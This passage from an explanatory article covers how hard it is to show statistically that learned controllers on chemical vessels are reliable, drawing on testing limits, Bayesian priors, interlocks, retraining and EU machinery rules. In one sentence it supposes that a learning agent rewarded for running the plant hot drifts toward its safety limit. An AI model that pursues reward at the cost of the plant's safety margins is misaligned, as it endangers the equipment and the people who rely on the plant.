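| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

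Four years of failure-free running at Yokkaichi is too short, by a factor of nearly nine, to demonstrate even the standard's weakest continuous level. The standard's levels apply to safety functions, so the comparison is fair when an owner relies on the learned policy itself to keep a vessel below its damage limit. It is a little unfair for a controller that only saves steam behind separate interlocks, which need not be a safety function.

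### Why more testing rarely closes the gap

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, the same fleet would need about 400 years.

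Kalra and Paddock add that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, the vessel would need eight years without a failure instead of 34, but a controller that just misses the standard would pass half the time. A fleet would save more time, since 100 identical vessels running the same policy would collect 34 years of experience in about four months. But this isn't an option for the owner of one vessel, and vessels with different wear are not identical.

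Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target typical of aircraft, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They also tried extrapolating from the fall in failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the trend implied that 23 more bugs had to be removed to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take 340,000 years.

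They allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. The vessel's controller seems to qualify, since it makes only 3.6 million decisions in 34 years. At a tenth of a second per decision, a simulator would finish the whole test in about 100 hours. But the resulting bound applies to the simulated vessel, so it covers a runaway reaction at 148 °C only if somebody knew about the runaway and programmed it into the simulator.

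### Conditions that have not occurred yet

Some faults cause errors so rarely that testing hardly ever finds them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. One such fault hardly matters, but a thousand would together cause an error every five years on average. A four-year test would still have a 45% chance of finding none of them, and repairing one that it did find would leave 999.

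External conditions can be just as rare. Suppose the vessel loses its cooling water during a heatwave once in 20 years on average. The chance that this does not happen in a given four-year period is 82%, so a policy that would handle it disastrously could easily have a clean record. The 3/n bound allows for this if the event is equally likely every year, because one failure in 20 years is well below the rate that four clean years can exclude.

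The bound does not account for a failure rate that rises over time. If deposits on the cooling surfaces will make the vessel overheat in its fifth summer, the first four years will be failure-free and the bound calculated from them will be wrong. Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate requires even more testing, because engineers then have to estimate it separately for each point in the system's life.

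### Adding what engineers already know

All these calculations treat the controller as a black box. Engineers usually know something about how it works, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the running time.

The result depends heavily on where they start. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who knows nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After a failure-free period t₀, this observer's probability of a further period t without failure is

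t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Four years without a failure thus give an even chance of four more, and a 17% chance of another 20. Littlewood and Strigini call the prior belief behind these figures rather unrealistic, but choosing a better one takes care. A distribution chosen for convenience can contain unintended assumptions, and with no failures in the data, those assumptions may determine the result.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the engineer states only how confident they are that the system meets some ambitious target, instead of choosing a curve. The method then assumes the least favourable curve consistent with that statement.

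Suppose the vessel's engineer wants to show that the rate of dangerous failures is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. From the design, the engineer is already 90% sure that it is no higher than 10⁻⁷. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the rate lies just above 10⁻⁵. A much higher rate would soon have caused a failure, whereas a rate just over the line can stay hidden longest. After n failure-free hours, the probability that the vessel meets the requirement is

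0.9 · e^(−n/10,000,000) / (0.9 · e^(−n/10,000,000) + 0.1 · e^(−n/100,000))

At 75,500 hours, a good vessel had a 99% chance of getting this far and a bad one 47%. The formula then gives 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. The engineer needs 8.6 years instead of 34. A sceptic who starts with only 10% confidence in the design needs 59:

| Years without failure | Probability, starting from 90% | Probability, starting from 10% |
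|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 14% |
| 8.6 | 95% | 19% |
| 20 | 98% | 39% |
| 59 | over 99% | 95% |

Four failure-free years raise the first engineer's confidence by only three percentage points. The engineer had nearly all of that confidence before the vessel started, so the argument is only as good as the reasons for the 90%.

A proof could supply such reasons. The numbers in the example would fit a shield with a theorem that limits the failure rate to 10⁻⁷ per hour and an engineer with a model confidence of 90%. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof can contain mistakes and that the formal description it covers may not match the real system. The model confidence is meant to cover that mismatch, but for the Gaussian process methods, Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive the crucial number from realistic knowledge of a plant. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the fraction of similar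 systems that passed the same checks and later turned out to be free of dangerous faults, but learning controllers on plants have very little such history.

Littlewood and Strigini doubt that prior belief can provide most of the support for a reliability claim. In their example, engineers want to conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, they must have believed before the 1,000 hours that the chance was already 46%. The objection is strongest for such extreme targets. When the target is only nine times beyond the available record, as for the weakest level of IEC 61508, a well-supported prior can make a practical difference.

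### A separate protection layer

An interlock can reduce the required hours without any appeal to belief. Damage then occurs only if the controller drives the vessel too far and the interlock also fails. If the controller needs the interlock r times per hour, and the interlock fails with probability q each time, the rate of damage is

r · q

Suppose the vessel runs for four years without ever needing its interlock, so r is below 0.00009 per hour. Suppose also that technicians have triggered the interlock 29 times while the vessel was cool, and it worked every time, so q is below 0.1. Their product is then below 0.00001 per hour, a bound that would otherwise take 34 years of failure-free running to establish. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90%.

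Multiplying the failure probabilities of the controller and interlock is valid only if the interlock is no more likely to fail when the controller does. If both rely on the same temperature sensor, a fault in it can make them fail together. Testing rarely reveals such shared causes of failure. Butler and Finelli describe redundant programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low. They also cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

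For that reason, Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions into separate subsystems simple enough to analyse. An interlock with its own sensor and valve fits this advice well, unlike a learned shield that shares its data with the policy.

### When the policy keeps learning

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. The agent that Luo and colleagues ran in two buildings received a new model every night. If it controls the plant for the next 24 hours without failure, the upper bound on that version's failure rate is 3/24 per hour, or one failure every eight hours. An agent that updates its policy after every action has no running time for its current policy.

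Even if the learning procedure stays the same, its hours can't simply be counted together, because its failure rate can change as the agent learns to behave differently. An agent that earns more reward by running the plant hot will move towards the operating limit as its confidence grows, so its early, cautious months are poor evidence about later ones. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about software repairs. A bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failure.

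Failure-free hours from an old policy may still count towards a new one. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to an engineer who believes that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Suppose the old policy has run for the 8.6 years in the example. By their formula, an engineer who is 99% sure that the new policy is no worse needs another 2.4 failure-free years to reach 95% confidence again. One who is only 80% sure needs about 22 years, which is more than the old policy needed, because the engineer had a strong belief in the old policy's design but is much less sure of the comparison. In either case, a policy retrained every month would be replaced before it had run long enough.

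Failure-free running in one set of conditions can count for much less in another, even when the software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software changes for future work.

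The most promising way to keep old evidence valid is to keep the protection layer unchanged while the policy learns. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem might hold a vehicle's overall failure rate roughly constant as its learned parts change. They call this a first approximation, because a new policy makes different mistakes, which the subsystem may handle less well. On the vessel, a new policy could also need the interlock ten times as often, which would make damage ten times as frequent even if the interlock were as reliable as before. The owner should therefore count the interlock's activations after every update.

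### Rules for components that keep learning

Current functional-safety guidance also separates the learning part from its protection. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, such as Yokkaichi's interlocks. The report is advisory, as Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains, and is a basis for a fuller specification, TS 22440. One part of TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

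The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must follow the older Machinery Directive until then, with no transitional phase in which they can choose between the two, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in to ensure safety. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also consider how a self-evolving machine will behave after it is sold, according to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, and the safety software must keep a record of its decisions.

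It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a policy that learned in a simulator and no longer changes. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training, whenever that took place. Intertek sells certification services, so it has an interest in a broad reading. Statistically, a frozen policy is very different from one that is still learning, because only the frozen policy can build up an operating record.

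A further amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It makes the Machinery Regulation, instead of the AI Act, the main source of technical requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission still has to add the detailed requirements through a further legal act, which is due by 2 August 2028 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

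The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Systems used solely to optimise performance no longer count as high-risk, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. A policy that only saves energy on the vessel, behind a conventional interlock, would probably be excluded. A learned shield would not be, because its purpose is safety.
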